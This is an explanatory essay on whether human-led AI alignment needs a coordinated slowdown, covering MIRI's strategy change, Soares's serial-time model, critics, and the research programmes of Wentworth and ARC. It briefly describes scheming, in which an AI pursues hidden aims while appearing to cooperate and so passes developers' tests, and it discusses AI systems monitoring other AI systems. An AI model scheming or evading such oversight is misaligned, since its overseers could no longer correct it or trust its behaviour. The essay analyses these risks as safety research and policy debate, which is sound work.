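# Is human-led AI alignment viable only with a slowdown or pause in AI development?

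## What exactly is being claimed?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Most of the difficulty comes from that last condition. Developers now shape a model's behaviour largely by training it towards answers that people rate highly. This works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI conceded in July 2023 that people will not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so the techniques then in use would not scale. *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to the subject by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, quotes that admission at length.

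Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, though forecasters define it in different ways. Superintelligence is AI substantially better than people at all cognitive tasks. The researchers most worried about alignment are worried about superintelligence, because a failure there might leave nobody able to try again. They also worry about scheming, in which an AI deliberately pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate, because a scheming system would pass the tests that developers use to correct weaker systems.

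In human-led alignment, people do the decisive research and don't rely on an AI to align a stronger AI. This research includes theory, such as the mathematics of how a goal could stay fixed while a system learns, and interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Researchers may still use AI as a minor tool, such as a coding assistant that tidies up a plotting script. In AI-assisted alignment, by contrast, AI systems do or check a decisive part of the work of aligning stronger AI.

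In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth criticized AI-assisted approaches as "Godzilla strategies". He compared using one AI to oversee another to asking Godzilla to protect Japan from Mega-Godzilla. He argued that the mayor of Tokyo should refuse even if the plan's designers have answered every objection the mayor can think of, because the plan is brittle. People use the second AI to catch problems they can't catch themselves, so if it fails, nobody is left to notice. Readers objected that engineers routinely build reliable machines from unreliable parts.

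### Slowdown, pause and halt

A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in how fast frontier AI, the most capable AI of its day, becomes more capable. A pause is a slowdown in which frontier capabilities stop advancing for a limited period. A halt is a pause with no fixed end date that lasts until developers meet stated safety conditions.

People who all say that AI is moving too fast can want quite different things. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic favoured having the option to slow or temporarily stop frontier development so that society and alignment research could keep up, in a statement reprinted in MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026). A month later, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), Anthropic endorsed an open letter that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed. The letter, from employees of the leading laboratories, called for tools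 to pace frontier development. MIRI goes considerably further and wants a halt. Its *About* page calls stopping AI development altogether until the alignment problem is solved "the only reasonable response".

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, goes further in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (2026), arguing that merely slowing the path to superintelligence would do nothing about the threat and that governments must prohibit it worldwide. The claim about slowing down seems right if a slowdown gives researchers two more years for work that needs thirty, but it is much less obviously right if they get the full thirty.

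Whatever its form, the slowdown in this argument has to be coordinated, meaning it binds every developer able to work at the frontier. As MIRI points out, a cautious laboratory that stops by itself does not prevent incautious ones from carrying on.

### The argument, step by step

The case for a slowdown begins with three premises.

1. Human-led alignment needs decades of research.
2. Unless somebody intervenes, AI that is dangerous when misaligned will arrive sooner than that.
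3. Only a coordinated slowdown can close the gap.

Human-led alignment is therefore viable only with a slowdown, where "viable" means that researchers have a real chance of finishing the work before anyone builds the AI it is meant to align.

4. Nobody can safely rely on AI-assisted alignment.

Given these premises, a slowdown looks like the only acceptable course. At the present pace, they rule out both strategies that rely on AI for a decisive part of the work of aligning a superintelligence and strategies that do not.

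The claim about decades concerns serial research time, the calendar time a line of research needs however many people work on it, because each step depends on the one before. More workers can finish parallelisable research sooner, because they can do its parts at the same time. If most alignment research turned out to be parallelisable, a big enough budget could shorten the time needed from decades, and the argument would fail at its first step. In *The Problem*, MIRI says it could easily see the task taking "multiple generations of researchers". That wording is strong but loose, since it gives a judgement of scale and not an estimate that anyone has derived.

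One commenter under MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* disagreed with that judgement and thought that people might solve technical alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner. The commenter argued that only ten or twenty people had ever tried original approaches, many of them with the same background assumptions. Physicists committed to absolute rest spent decades looking for the ether, and then special relativity came quickly. The analogy shows that a stalled field can advance suddenly, but it gives no reason to expect a breakthrough by any particular date, so a plan that needs one within ten years is a gamble.

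In a poll in autumn 2023, most MIRI researchers forecast when AGI would arrive. The median forecast was nine years and the mean was 14.6, with one outlier at 52. *The Problem* (2025) says MIRI is uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. If AGI arrived in nine years and a research programme took thirty (a figure chosen only for illustration), the research would finish twenty-one years after AGI.

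Either faster research or later AI could close that gap. A commenter under the Effective Altruism Forum copy of MIRI's update inferred that if we cannot speed up alignment work, we have to slow down capabilities work. The third premise therefore has to exclude every way of speeding up the human research. One way is to spend more money, but MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would pick out solutions that work. Another is to make the researchers cleverer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, both think that people should not attempt technical alignment at their current level of cognitive ability, and should first enhance human intelligence, for example by uploading human minds to computers. But enhancement would presumably take a long time too, so this route needs the slowdown at least as much as unenhanced human research does.

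### What depends on what

The first conclusion does not depend on the premise about AI assistance. Even if AI systems turn out to be excellent and trustworthy alignment researchers, human-led alignment would still take decades and dangerous AI would still arrive first, so human-led alignment would still not be viable without a slowdown. That would matter much less, though, because AI systems could do the alignment work instead. So someone can fully accept the first conclusion and take it as a reason to put AI systems to work on alignment as fast as possible.

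Showing that AI systems can do sound alignment research would weaken the claim that a slowdown is the only acceptable course, but not the claim that human-led alignment requires one. Showing that people could finish the research in eight years would weaken both claims.

The second conclusion also depends on an unstated judgement about risk. Whether something is "acceptable", or something we "cannot safely rely on", depends on how large a chance of catastrophe one will tolerate and how much harm a slowdown would do. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction without an aggressive policy response above 90%, so for them this is hardly a close call. Others who have thought about the arguments for years give lower estimates. A participant in the discussion on *Seth Herd's Shortform*, a page of short posts on the forum LessWrong, named Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah as long-standing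 alignment researchers whose estimates are much lower than MIRI's, though higher than those of newer optimists. The same page includes a short summary of the whole dispute, which says that if alignment is very hard, AI should be shut down, and if it is less hard, people should work mainly on alignment. A reply disputed that the difficulty of alignment and the choice of policy are so neatly linked. That objection seems right, because a person who thinks alignment is only moderately hard could still want more time for it, and a person who thinks it is very hard could still think a global shutdown is hopeless.

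A slowdown could be necessary without being sufficient. MIRI's doubts about crash programmes are mostly about organisation rather than time. *The Problem* argues that a programme needs experts who can recognise a bad proposal, but that whoever picks them needs the same rare expertise and must choose from a crowd with strong incentives to exaggerate how promising their favourite ideas are. The programme's leaders would also have to be willing to reject every proposal, possibly for years. Thirty extra years would give such people time to emerge, but would not guarantee that anyone listened to them. A slowdown could also end too early, or people could spend it on the wrong research.

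### Who holds which view

The answers to two questions, who does the alignment research and whether AI development slows down, combine to give four positions. People's views do not fit these positions perfectly, and there is one that nobody clearly holds.

On the AI-assisted side, the computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to keep control by using AI systems to monitor other AI systems, with aligned AIs staying ahead of misaligned ones. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Barak thinks the present path leads to a quick loss of control. Mowshowitz adds that even Barak's plan would need a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak does not know how to set. On this account, Barak holds the AI-assisted view but also needs a slowdown.

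It is harder to find anyone who recommends AI-assisted alignment at full speed as the best plan. The writer Scott Alexander comes closest. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), Alexander thinks a global pause is the best plan but an unlikely one, and expects many of the futures that go well to come without it. Mowshowitz also describes him as opposed to telling safety-minded companies and employees to stop unilaterally, because that would ruin the fallback plan. That fallback is alignment work inside companies that keep building, and much of that work is likely to rely on AI.

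| | No slowdown | With a slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Human-led research** | MIRI until the early 2020s, when it still put more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement | MIRI now: halt progress towards superintelligence until people know how to align it |
| **AI-assisted research** | No clean holder; the nearest is Scott Alexander, who prepares for this case but prefers a pause | Boaz Barak, in Mowshowitz's account: AI systems monitor AI systems, under a cap on the rate of progress |

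MIRI appears twice because it changed its position, and how it did so is the clearest practical example of the two conclusions coming together.

### How MIRI changed course

Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was wrong, and by about 2003 the work had turned to alignment. From 2013 MIRI concentrated on Agent Foundations, a programme of mathematical theory about goal-directed systems, and in 2017 it added more engineering-heavy research. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the newer research had "largely failed". On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy in a post that was ostensibly an April Fool's joke. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus,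 2025) quotes the post's opening, where Yudkowsky calls it obvious that humanity will not solve alignment.

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, made the change formal in a strategy update in January 2024. He listed policy, communications and research as the objectives and said that the first two would probably take priority. His reason for demoting research was very close to the first conclusion above. MIRI had grown more pessimistic that technical alignment work would produce results in time unless policy gave the field longer. He wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity's understanding had "drastically changed" and developers could keep such systems out of malicious or careless hands. Failing that, he wanted governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to impose a halt later.

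Bourgon was pessimistic about technical solutions whether they came from humans or AIs, and he did not argue separately against AI-assisted alignment. He thought policy efforts were "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan was even less likely to. His hopes had risen because the public and policymakers took arguments about AI risk more seriously in 2023 than MIRI had expected.

Some people in and around MIRI saw how much the new strategy depended on pessimism about alignment. Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, dissented in the update's footnotes, arguing that research remained MIRI's comparative advantage in the medium to long term and should shift towards work that supports regulation. In the discussion below the update, one defender of the new strategy said they would be much less keen on government intervention without the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time.

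MIRI's publications since then have mostly been about stopping frontier AI development. Its April 2024 newsletter discussed agreements to put the brakes on frontier AI for "a very long time", and *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, published in May, said the aim was to persuade major powers to shut down frontier development worldwide. *The Problem* then stated the missing premise explicitly, calling plans to use unaligned AIs to align a superintelligence "similarly unsound". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI's governance staff, compared four scenarios and found an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all except the one where the world builds an off switch and halts development.

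In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and current understanding would kill everyone (quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*). The reference to current techniques and understanding leaves room for a better-informed attempt later, but Soares no longer looks to technical research for a solution. In an interview for Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), he proposed a political solution in which the United States and China track advanced chips as they would fissile material.

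MIRI has also drafted a sample international treaty and started a daily news service on AI. In November 2026, it launched an advertising campaign against superintelligence. A LessWrong user, rcc (2026), criticised the campaign in *rcc's Shortform* for never defining "superintelligence". MIRI still does alignment research, but its *Research* page now describes this work as "a fairly small part" of the organisation's activities.

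## Why would human-led alignment take decades?

The main argument that alignment needs decades comes from Nate Soares, who made it in 2022 in response to a claim he kept hearing from researchers. They admitted that their work made AI more capable, but said it did good on balance because it advanced alignment more. Soares objected that they were counting labour, when he thought the scarce input was calendar time.

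Extra labour speeds up only the parts of the research that can be done in parallel. A project could therefore save alignment researchers an enormous amount of labour and still leave them worse off if it also brought AGI closer, because they would have less time for the parts that must be done in sequence.

### The toy model

Soares illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research, 900 of which come in five-year chunks that people can work on in parallel. A team of 180 competent people would finish those in five years. Soares thought it more realistic to imagine 1,800 people working for ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time, which also yields 900 useful person-years (1,800 × 10 × 0.1 × 0.5). The remaining 100 person-years form four chunks of 25 years each, and adding staff would not speed up any of them.

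Now suppose AGI is 26 years away. Researchers who start on all four serial chunks today finish with a year to spare. If a discovery completed all 900 person-years of parallel work but made AGI arrive two years earlier, they would miss the deadline by a year, because AGI would be 24 years away and the serial chunks would still take 25. The discovery would do 90% of the total work, but the researchers wouldn't need it, since they could finish the parallel work in five or ten years anyway.

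Twenty-six years is enough only if the four chunks can run in parallel. Done one after another, they would take a century.

| How the four chunks depend on one another | Years needed | If AGI is 26 years away | If AGI is 24 years away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four run at once | 25 | Done with 1 year to spare | 1 year too late |
| Two run at once, then the other two | 50 | 24 years too late | 26 years too late |
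| One after another | 100 | 74 years too late | 76 years too late |

In the top row, where the chunks run in parallel, losing two years would make the researchers fail, and a slowdown of a year or two would make up for the loss. In the bottom row, where the chunks run in sequence, the two years make no difference because the researchers would fail anyway and need about 75 more years. Soares's warning about small losses of time applies to the top row, which is the optimistic case.

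One of his readers restated the model as three parts that must be done one after another, each taking at least five years, for a minimum of fifteen years. The reader added that such a minimum might arise because people run out of separate things to do as more of them join. Eventually a newcomer can only work on a project that somebody else is already doing, without making it go any faster.

Soares used the model to argue against waiting until AGI is near to do alignment work. He imagined a conscientious AI developer who says that the world should build up to the brink of AGI and then stop to do alignment properly. The developer expects that by then there would be a real artificial mind to study, and that the best scientists would want to study it and have plenty of funding. Even the few calendar years that might remain would then provide a great many researcher-years. Soares doubted that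 the world would behave so sensibly. Even if it did, he thought, a step that takes 25 years could not be completed in five.

### Which research is serial?

Soares's clearest example of parallelisable work is what he called "AI psychologizing". If people had built a fairly comprehensible artificial mind and had good tools for looking inside it, many researchers could each study a different part and pool their findings. His clearest example of serial work is developing a theoretical understanding of minds and optimisation, or more generally any work that depends on finding the right concepts. Most alignment research falls somewhere between the two. As a rule of thumb, he thought work is more parallelisable the closer it stays to observing how present systems behave, and more serial the more it needs a good theory first.

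Even the work in between has parts that must be done in order. A reader pointed out that interpretability researchers had to find out how best to interpret transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, before many people could apply the method.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar argument in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance* (2013), nine years before the toy model. He said that the most likely reason for failing to build a friendly AI was the "total serial research depth" of the theory it required. He expected safety work to depend more on mathematics and insight, whereas people could cobble together an unfriendly AI from many separate pieces. Extra money and people would therefore help unfriendly AI more than friendly AI. He concluded, with some discomfort, that slower economic growth might be good.

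John Wentworth argued in *The Plan* (2021), an account of his research priorities, that the concepts have to come first. Engineers often build a crude version, see what goes wrong and improve it, but this works only if they can tell when a new version is closer to the goal. A company that keeps testing changes to its website won't become profitable if it measures the wrong thing, and extending the range of gliders won't get anyone to the moon. Researchers can invent measures of alignment and improve their scores, but Wentworth did not expect higher scores to mean that a much more capable AI would be safe.

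Wentworth called the field "fundamentally confused". Someone who wants to put a new satellite into orbit knows which subproblems to solve, which approximations work and which details are safe to ignore. Alignment researchers have answers to the same questions about their own work, but he thought there were strong reasons to expect those answers to fail on new kinds of system. For example, nobody had a general account of what it means for one agent to try to help another when the two understand the world in completely different ways.

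Soares also argues that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that quadrupling a team of highly skilled researchers doesn't get the job done in a quarter of the time. A new researcher with real vision tends to set off in a new direction. Yudkowsky's and Paul Christiano's programmes had no synergy, and adding Wentworth sped up neither. Assistants and a few like-minded colleagues might double such a researcher's speed. Soares had tried several ways to get people who could each lead research to work in the same direction, and had failed.

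In his simplified version, every visionary's path leads to a solution after 30 years, so adding visionaries doesn't bring the solution any sooner. He conceded that real paths differ in length, so extra people do help a little. How much they help depends on the spread, and each addition helps less than the one before. If, for example, paths varied evenly between 20 and 40 years and nobody could tell which were short, one researcher would take 30 years on average. The fastest of four researchers on separate paths would take 24 years on average, and the fastest of nine would take 22. With a hundred, the average would be close to 20 years, and no number of researchers could bring it below that.

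Finally, Soares thinks technical fields often form around slightly wrong ideas. The founders can't think beyond those ideas, but their students learn enough to understand the problem and are young enough to approach it differently. If alignment needed three such generational changes, a last-minute crash programme would not be enough. He thought even 25 years was fast for this sort of process.

### Does the history bear him out?

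Soares gives analysis (the rigorous theory behind calculus), meta-mathematics and quantum physics as fields that developed in this way.

Quantum physics fits this pattern rather well, with one slightly wrong framework and one young physicist's replacement for it in 25 years. Max Planck introduced the quantum in 1900. In 1913 Niels Bohr used it in a model of the atom that was still half classical, and physicists spent the following decade patching that model. Then in 1925 Werner Heisenberg, who was 23 and had learned physics from people working on those patches, gave up on electron orbits. Youth may have helped, but it clearly wasn't essential, since Erwin Schrödinger arrived at an equivalent theory within months at 38, and Max Born, who helped turn Heisenberg's idea into a proper theory, was 42.

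Analysis took far longer. Newton and Leibniz both had the calculus by the 1670s, but mathematicians did not put it on a sound footing until the nineteenth century, with Cauchy's textbook of 1821 and Weierstrass's lectures some decades later. In the meantime they used it constantly and with great success, even though they couldn't defend its foundations. The methods came before the concepts, which is the reverse of what Soares expects for alignment. He could fairly reply that a mathematician with a shaky idea of the infinitely small risked only a wrong answer.

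The time a field took is only an upper bound on the time its serial work required. Physicists got from Planck to Heisenberg in 25 years with no deadline and a world war in the middle, so the serial work may have needed far less time. Almost nobody in the eighteenth century treated the foundations of calculus as urgent. On the other hand, Soares's examples are all fields that eventually succeeded, so they may understate how long hard problems can take. A commenter mentioned the interpretation of quantum mechanics, which physicists still dispute after a century and many professors have given up trying to understand.

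Soares also says that it is hard to get something like general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, unless a researcher retreats "to a mountain lair for a handful of years". Einstein did need about eight years, from his first insight in 1907 to the finished equations in 1915, but he didn't work alone. In 1912 he turned to his friend Marcel Grossmann for the geometry he lacked, which other mathematicians had been developing since the 1850s for unrelated reasons. Grothendieck did much of his rebuilding in a large seminar near Paris through the 1960s, with students and colleagues working out whole parts of the theory and Jean Dieudonné helping to write it up. That looks like a very successful case of stacking, although it needed a single dominant figure whose vision the others were willing to adopt.

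Yudkowsky has noted that AI researchers took several decades to get from sigmoid activation functions to ReLUs. An activation function determines how strongly an artificial neuron responds to its input, and the ReLU is about as simple as one could be, since it passes on positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a field can take that long over something so simple, it may take just as long over a simple solution to alignment. But the delay is weak evidence for serial depth, because Kunihiko Fukushima had already used the same function in 1969. For most of the delay, researchers lacked the data and computing power to discover how much it mattered.

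### What critics replied

Several readers of Soares's argument noticed that his examples came from mathematics and theoretical physics. One called such work "almost uniquely serial among human activities" and said engineering is much more parallel, citing the burst of technical progress in wartime. A defender of Soares answered that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody can specify what a solution would involve, even in principle, and a field has to move from philosophy to mathematics before it can reach engineering. Once somebody has the framework, a huge number of engineers can help build on it.

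This answer is reasonable, but it changes the toy model. If the engineers have to wait for the framework, the parallel work comes after the serial work, and the time needed rises from 25 years to at least 30. AGI in 26 years would then arrive too soon even if nobody lost any time. The answer also assumes that alignment depends on a theory, which people who think a complete theory is unnecessary would not accept.

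Another critic, commenting on Yudkowsky's 2013 post, argued that institutions already make serial work parallel reasonably well, through peer review for example, and that mathematicians had explored new areas quickly as a result. Yudkowsky partly agreed, saying in the same discussion that he would consider trusting a sufficiently competent government with a secret project of thousands of researchers, modeled on the Manhattan Project. He said this would let safety work run more in parallel but might not remove the need for serial depth. Ten years later, someone started the thread *How to parallelize "inherently" serial theory work* (2023) to ask for ways to do it, acknowledging that the task might look impossible. Grothendieck's seminar suggests that such work can sometimes be parallelized.

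It is also unclear how anyone would know which work is serial. A commenter argued that putting serial work first makes most sense for somebody who can already see how to divide up the problem. Real institutions allocate people badly, and they may have to do a lot of parallelisable research to find out which serial questions matter. When another reader asked why Soares's argument needed this foresight, the commenter conceded that it didn't strictly need it, but said that without it there is less reason to favour work that merely looks serial.

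That seems right as advice to an individual researcher, but it does less to weaken the claim that human-led alignment would take decades. If some step takes 25 years, failing to identify it doesn't make it shorter, and people who can't identify it will probably start it late. The uncertainty does widen the range of possible timelines in both directions, since ordinary experimental work might also reveal a shortcut that makes the long step unnecessary.

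The most troublesome objection is about feedback. One reader said that people are bad at reasoning from first principles and tend to go wildly wrong without correction from reality. If so, thirty years of theory might lead researchers to confident but wrong conclusions.

Yudkowsky and Soares largely agree. In *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, a page on their book's website, they say humanity could probably align artificial superintelligence (ASI) in a hundred years with unlimited retries. They think people given three hundred years, but no chance to see what happens when an AI becomes radically smarter, would very likely settle on a wrong answer. They compare this to astronomy, where scholars agreed that the Sun went round the Earth until Galileo saw moons circling Jupiter. They argue that the observation refuting a popular alignment theory would be a superintelligence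 destroying everyone who believed it.

The astronomy example is slightly oversimplified. Jupiter's moons showed that not everything circles the Earth, but they did not show that the Earth moves. Astronomers could still believe that the planets went round the Sun while the Sun went round the Earth. Johannes Kepler had already worked out the elliptical orbit of Mars before the moons were discovered, mostly by carefully studying existing measurements that Tycho Brahe had made without a telescope.

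Wentworth also wants theory to grow out of repeated contact with real systems. He describes his aim as a "thermometer of abstraction", an instrument that would reliably pick out the high-level concepts in a system and display them in a standard form. Researchers could test a theory of agents on bacteria, markets and existing neural networks, none of which could kill everyone if the theory were wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the results would still hold for a superintelligence. If they are right, a slowdown would also be less useful, because researchers would have extra decades but still lack the crucial evidence, and would still reach a wrong answer.

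### Has anyone estimated the time?

Soares chose the 25 years in his toy model to show how serial time works, not as an estimate, and said that his real picture of the research was more complicated. One reader of his argument about stacking asked whether anyone had tried to estimate what fraction of alignment research is serial, and got no reply.

The closest that pessimists come to an estimate is a comparison in Yudkowsky's 2023 Time article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He wrote that AI had taken more than 60 years to get from the first proposals to its abilities at that date, and that making superhuman intelligence safe "could very reasonably take at least half that long", which implies 30 years or more. However, the 60 years were spent developing AI's capabilities, which is a different task from making it safe, and he doesn't explain why he chose half.

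A commenter on Soares's stacking argument based an estimate on the sociology of science. In the commenter's experience, intellectually demanding new fields need at least 30 to 40 years to mature, because students first follow the founders and only the next generation criticises them. Alignment was then perhaps 10 to 15 years old, so the commenter expected it to need another 25 to 35 years, though the subtraction gives 15 to 30. This is a rule of thumb about how academic fields usually develop, so it doesn't establish how fast a field could move under pressure.

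Wentworth was much more hopeful. In *The Plan*, he expected AGI in perhaps 10 to 15 years and still gave his approach a better than even chance of working in time. He was confident largely because he expected the field to go from not knowing which questions to ask to having a workable paradigm within about five years. He said he based that estimate on the current rate of progress and a gut feeling about how close the right ideas were. He blamed MIRI's slow progress on the questions it had asked. MIRI had tried to design an AI with particular guarantees, whereas he wanted to understand agents in general, which he thought would be easier because nature and the economy supply many examples to study.

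People who plan slowdowns also have to choose how long they should last. In AI 2040: Plan A, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his team, the United States and China agree to hold back superintelligence until 2040. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* calls the delay "a cautious decade". That decade also has to be long enough to spread the technology's power widely. The figure shows how much time the planners would ask for, but it isn't evidence that ten years would be enough.

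### "Will need" and "might need"

Almost no one cited here says outright that alignment will take decades. Soares wrote that a lot of serial work is "plausibly" needed, and Yudkowsky's Time article says only that alignment "could" take that long. In the 2013 discussion, Yudkowsky gave odds of between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 (roughly 67% to 80%) that safe AI involves problems of insight that parallelise poorly compared with the ways of building unsafe AI. Those odds leave a fair chance that he was wrong, and they don't cover how many years the problems would take.

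Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was even vaguer about how long alignment would take, and he was probably right to be. He wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that nobody can put a timeline on scientific breakthroughs in such a young field, so "even decades might or might not be enough time". He nevertheless wanted the world to pause AI development.

The same ambiguity came up over MIRI's draft treaty. A critic complained that the paper behind it didn't clearly separate the claim that the world needs to halt for decades from the claim that it might need to, and the critic accepted only the weaker claim. The critic also thought it was wrong to maximise calendar time alone, since researchers would learn more from a year with smarter AI systems to experiment on and more computing power. The paper's reasoning is closer to the weaker claim. It says that a pause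 of about five years could reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and that because nobody knows how hard alignment is, governments should prepare for a long halt in case researchers need one.

The possibility that human-led alignment will take decades is enough to justify wanting more time, even for someone who doesn't expect it to take that long. But it doesn't show that human-led alignment is viable only with a slowdown. For that to be true, the quick routes would need to have no real chance of working. Someone who thinks Wentworth's sort of optimism has a one in four chance of being right should conclude that human-led research without a slowdown would probably fail but could succeed.

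More time may also raise the chance of success gradually, with no fixed number of years that researchers must reach. In another discussion of mathematical approaches, a commenter guessed that ten extra years might add about 25 percentage points to the chance of success, taking it from 1% to 26% or from 50% to 75%, because people had done so little of the work so far. The commenter also warned against trusting anyone's estimate, because Yudkowsky and Christiano still disagree widely after years of thinking about the same problem.

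## How far has alignment theory come?

Nobody can yet use alignment theory to check whether a frontier model is safe. Theorists may have needed more years, more colleagues, or an idea that nobody has had. Since any of these could explain the slow progress, it doesn't necessarily show that the rest of the work will need decades, though pessimists often read it that way.

MIRI's Agent Foundations programme is the oldest serious attempt at a theory of alignment. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published its best-known result, Garrabrant induction, which is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. Someone who hasn't computed the trillionth digit of π should give it a 50% chance of being even, but standard probability theory treats every mathematical fact as already known. Garrabrant's algorithm works like a betting market in which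 simple programs trade on mathematical claims. It sets prices so that no efficient trader can win unlimited money while risking a limited amount, and those prices serve as the probabilities. This was a real advance on an old problem, but the algorithm is far too slow for practical use and doesn't provide a way to control an AI's goals.

### Concepts that any mind would find

Aiming an AI at something people value requires first finding something inside the AI that corresponds to it, which may not exist. Wentworth is working on this problem, and the first step in the 2023 version of his agenda, *The Plan*, is to understand agency and abstraction well enough to build interpretability tools that keep working on new systems. Researchers would then search an AI's internal concepts for a good target and redirect its planning towards it.

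The scheme depends on natural abstraction, the idea that very different minds would settle on many of the same high-level concepts because of how the world is built. Wentworth's standard example is a gas in a box. Every collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their speeds, so soon even a superintelligence couldn't predict where each one will go. Only a few quantities remain useful for prediction, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume, so a human, an alien and an AI would all end up using them.

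Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell turned this intuition into the definition of a "natural latent", a summary of a system that meets two conditions. Redundancy means that an observer can work out the summary, at least approximately, from many different parts of the system. Mediation means that once the observer knows the summary, looking at one part doesn't further help to predict another.

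If a coin of unknown bias is flipped 10,000 times, either half of the flips is enough to estimate the bias to within about 1.4 percentage points. Someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about the second half by studying the first. The bias is therefore a natural latent. The result of the 17th flip isn't one, because it appears in only one half. The fact that the coin favours heads also isn't one. Either half would usually reveal it, but someone who knew only that fact could still predict the second half better by looking at the first.

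Wentworth and Lorell proved that when two agents make the same predictions, any concept of one agent that meets the conditions for a "natural latent" can be translated into the other's concepts, however differently they model the world. In the 2025 update of *The Plan*, Wentworth says natural latents are arguably the only rigorous foothold anyone has on the core problem.

They don't yet have the next one, and Wentworth describes the search for it as "wide open, very exploratory". Natural latents help pick out which quantities matter in a high-level description, but not the laws that connect them. In an electronic circuit, for example, they might identify the voltages and currents without giving Ohm's law. Researchers understand even less about how a neural network stores such concepts, which they would need to know to find a target inside the network.

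Commenters on the update doubted that the theory would extend to the concepts that matter most. One argued that love and humour may be natural concepts for humans but not for an AI with a different kind of mind. Another questioned Wentworth's hope that the diagrams used throughout engineering reflect something general about nature, suggesting that people may draw boxes and arrows only because they can't keep track of many interacting causes at once. For example, nobody draws a diagram to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C, because it would need far too many arrows.

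The 2025 update gives no estimate of how long the rest will take. In December 2021, Wentworth forecast that the field would have a workable paradigm in about five years, or by the end of 2026. That seems unlikely, because the programme is still looking for its second foothold. A critic also reminded him that in 2024 he and Lorell had thought they would need to be three or four times as productive to feel roughly on track. The critic blamed their method, arguing that they had jumped from a few examples to a general theory when they should have studied many particular concepts closely and generalised slowly, as Francis Bacon recommended.

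### Explaining a network without sampling it

If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million random tests will miss it 99.9% of the time. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit, wants to estimate such risks from the network's internal workings, without having to observe a failure first. Developers could then train the model to reduce the estimated risk.

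Mike Winer explains the approach in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), published by ARC. His central rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour already observed. He illustrates it with the problem of finding the average score of all whole numbers up to 2³⁰, which is about a billion. A number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 12 is 2 × 2 × 3, so it scores −1.

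The obvious method is to sample. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers at random and finds that 540 score +1 and 460 score −1. The sample's average score is 80 ÷ 1,000, or 0.08, and the sampler assumes that the other billion numbers have the same average score.

Before any numbers are checked, Winer's alternative estimates the average as zero, because the two scores should be about equally common. Knowing one number's score shouldn't help predict another's, so the same 1,000 checks only add their own sum of 80 to the estimated total. That total covers about a billion numbers, so the new estimate of the average is 80 ÷ 2³⁰, or about 0.00000007. The true average is within a thousandth of zero, so this method does much better.

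The method works only if its starting assumptions hold, and nobody has proved that the scores are independent in the required sense. ARC relies on what it calls the no-coincidence principle, which says that if an estimate of this kind fails badly, some structure must explain the failure. Researchers can then give the estimator that structure as advice.

ARC's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every neural network architecture has a method of this kind that does at least as well as sampling, on average over random versions of the network. ARC's best result is an algorithm that does this for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network. It starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates the mean, variance and finer measures of the distribution's shape at each layer in turn, up to the output. For most settings of the weights, it estimates the average output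 to a given accuracy with less computation than sampling.

Those weights are random, though, so the networks have learned nothing. ARC made this progress by moving to simpler systems. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, the team had earlier studied methods that use a model's internals to estimate the probability of rare outputs. These methods beat naive sampling, and the team then turned to random networks to look for a theory.

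The estimates for random networks fail once training puts structure into a network. ARC plans to watch that structure form during training, because cryptographers have good reason to think that someone could hide it completely in the finished weights. Winer admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and turning it into advice. He says that continued failure to produce good toy examples would be "a huge red flag". ARC has also spent little time on real-world data or on what behaviour to reward, which he considers the most neglected part of the agenda. He expects it will be years before anyone can test ARC's techniques for that part.

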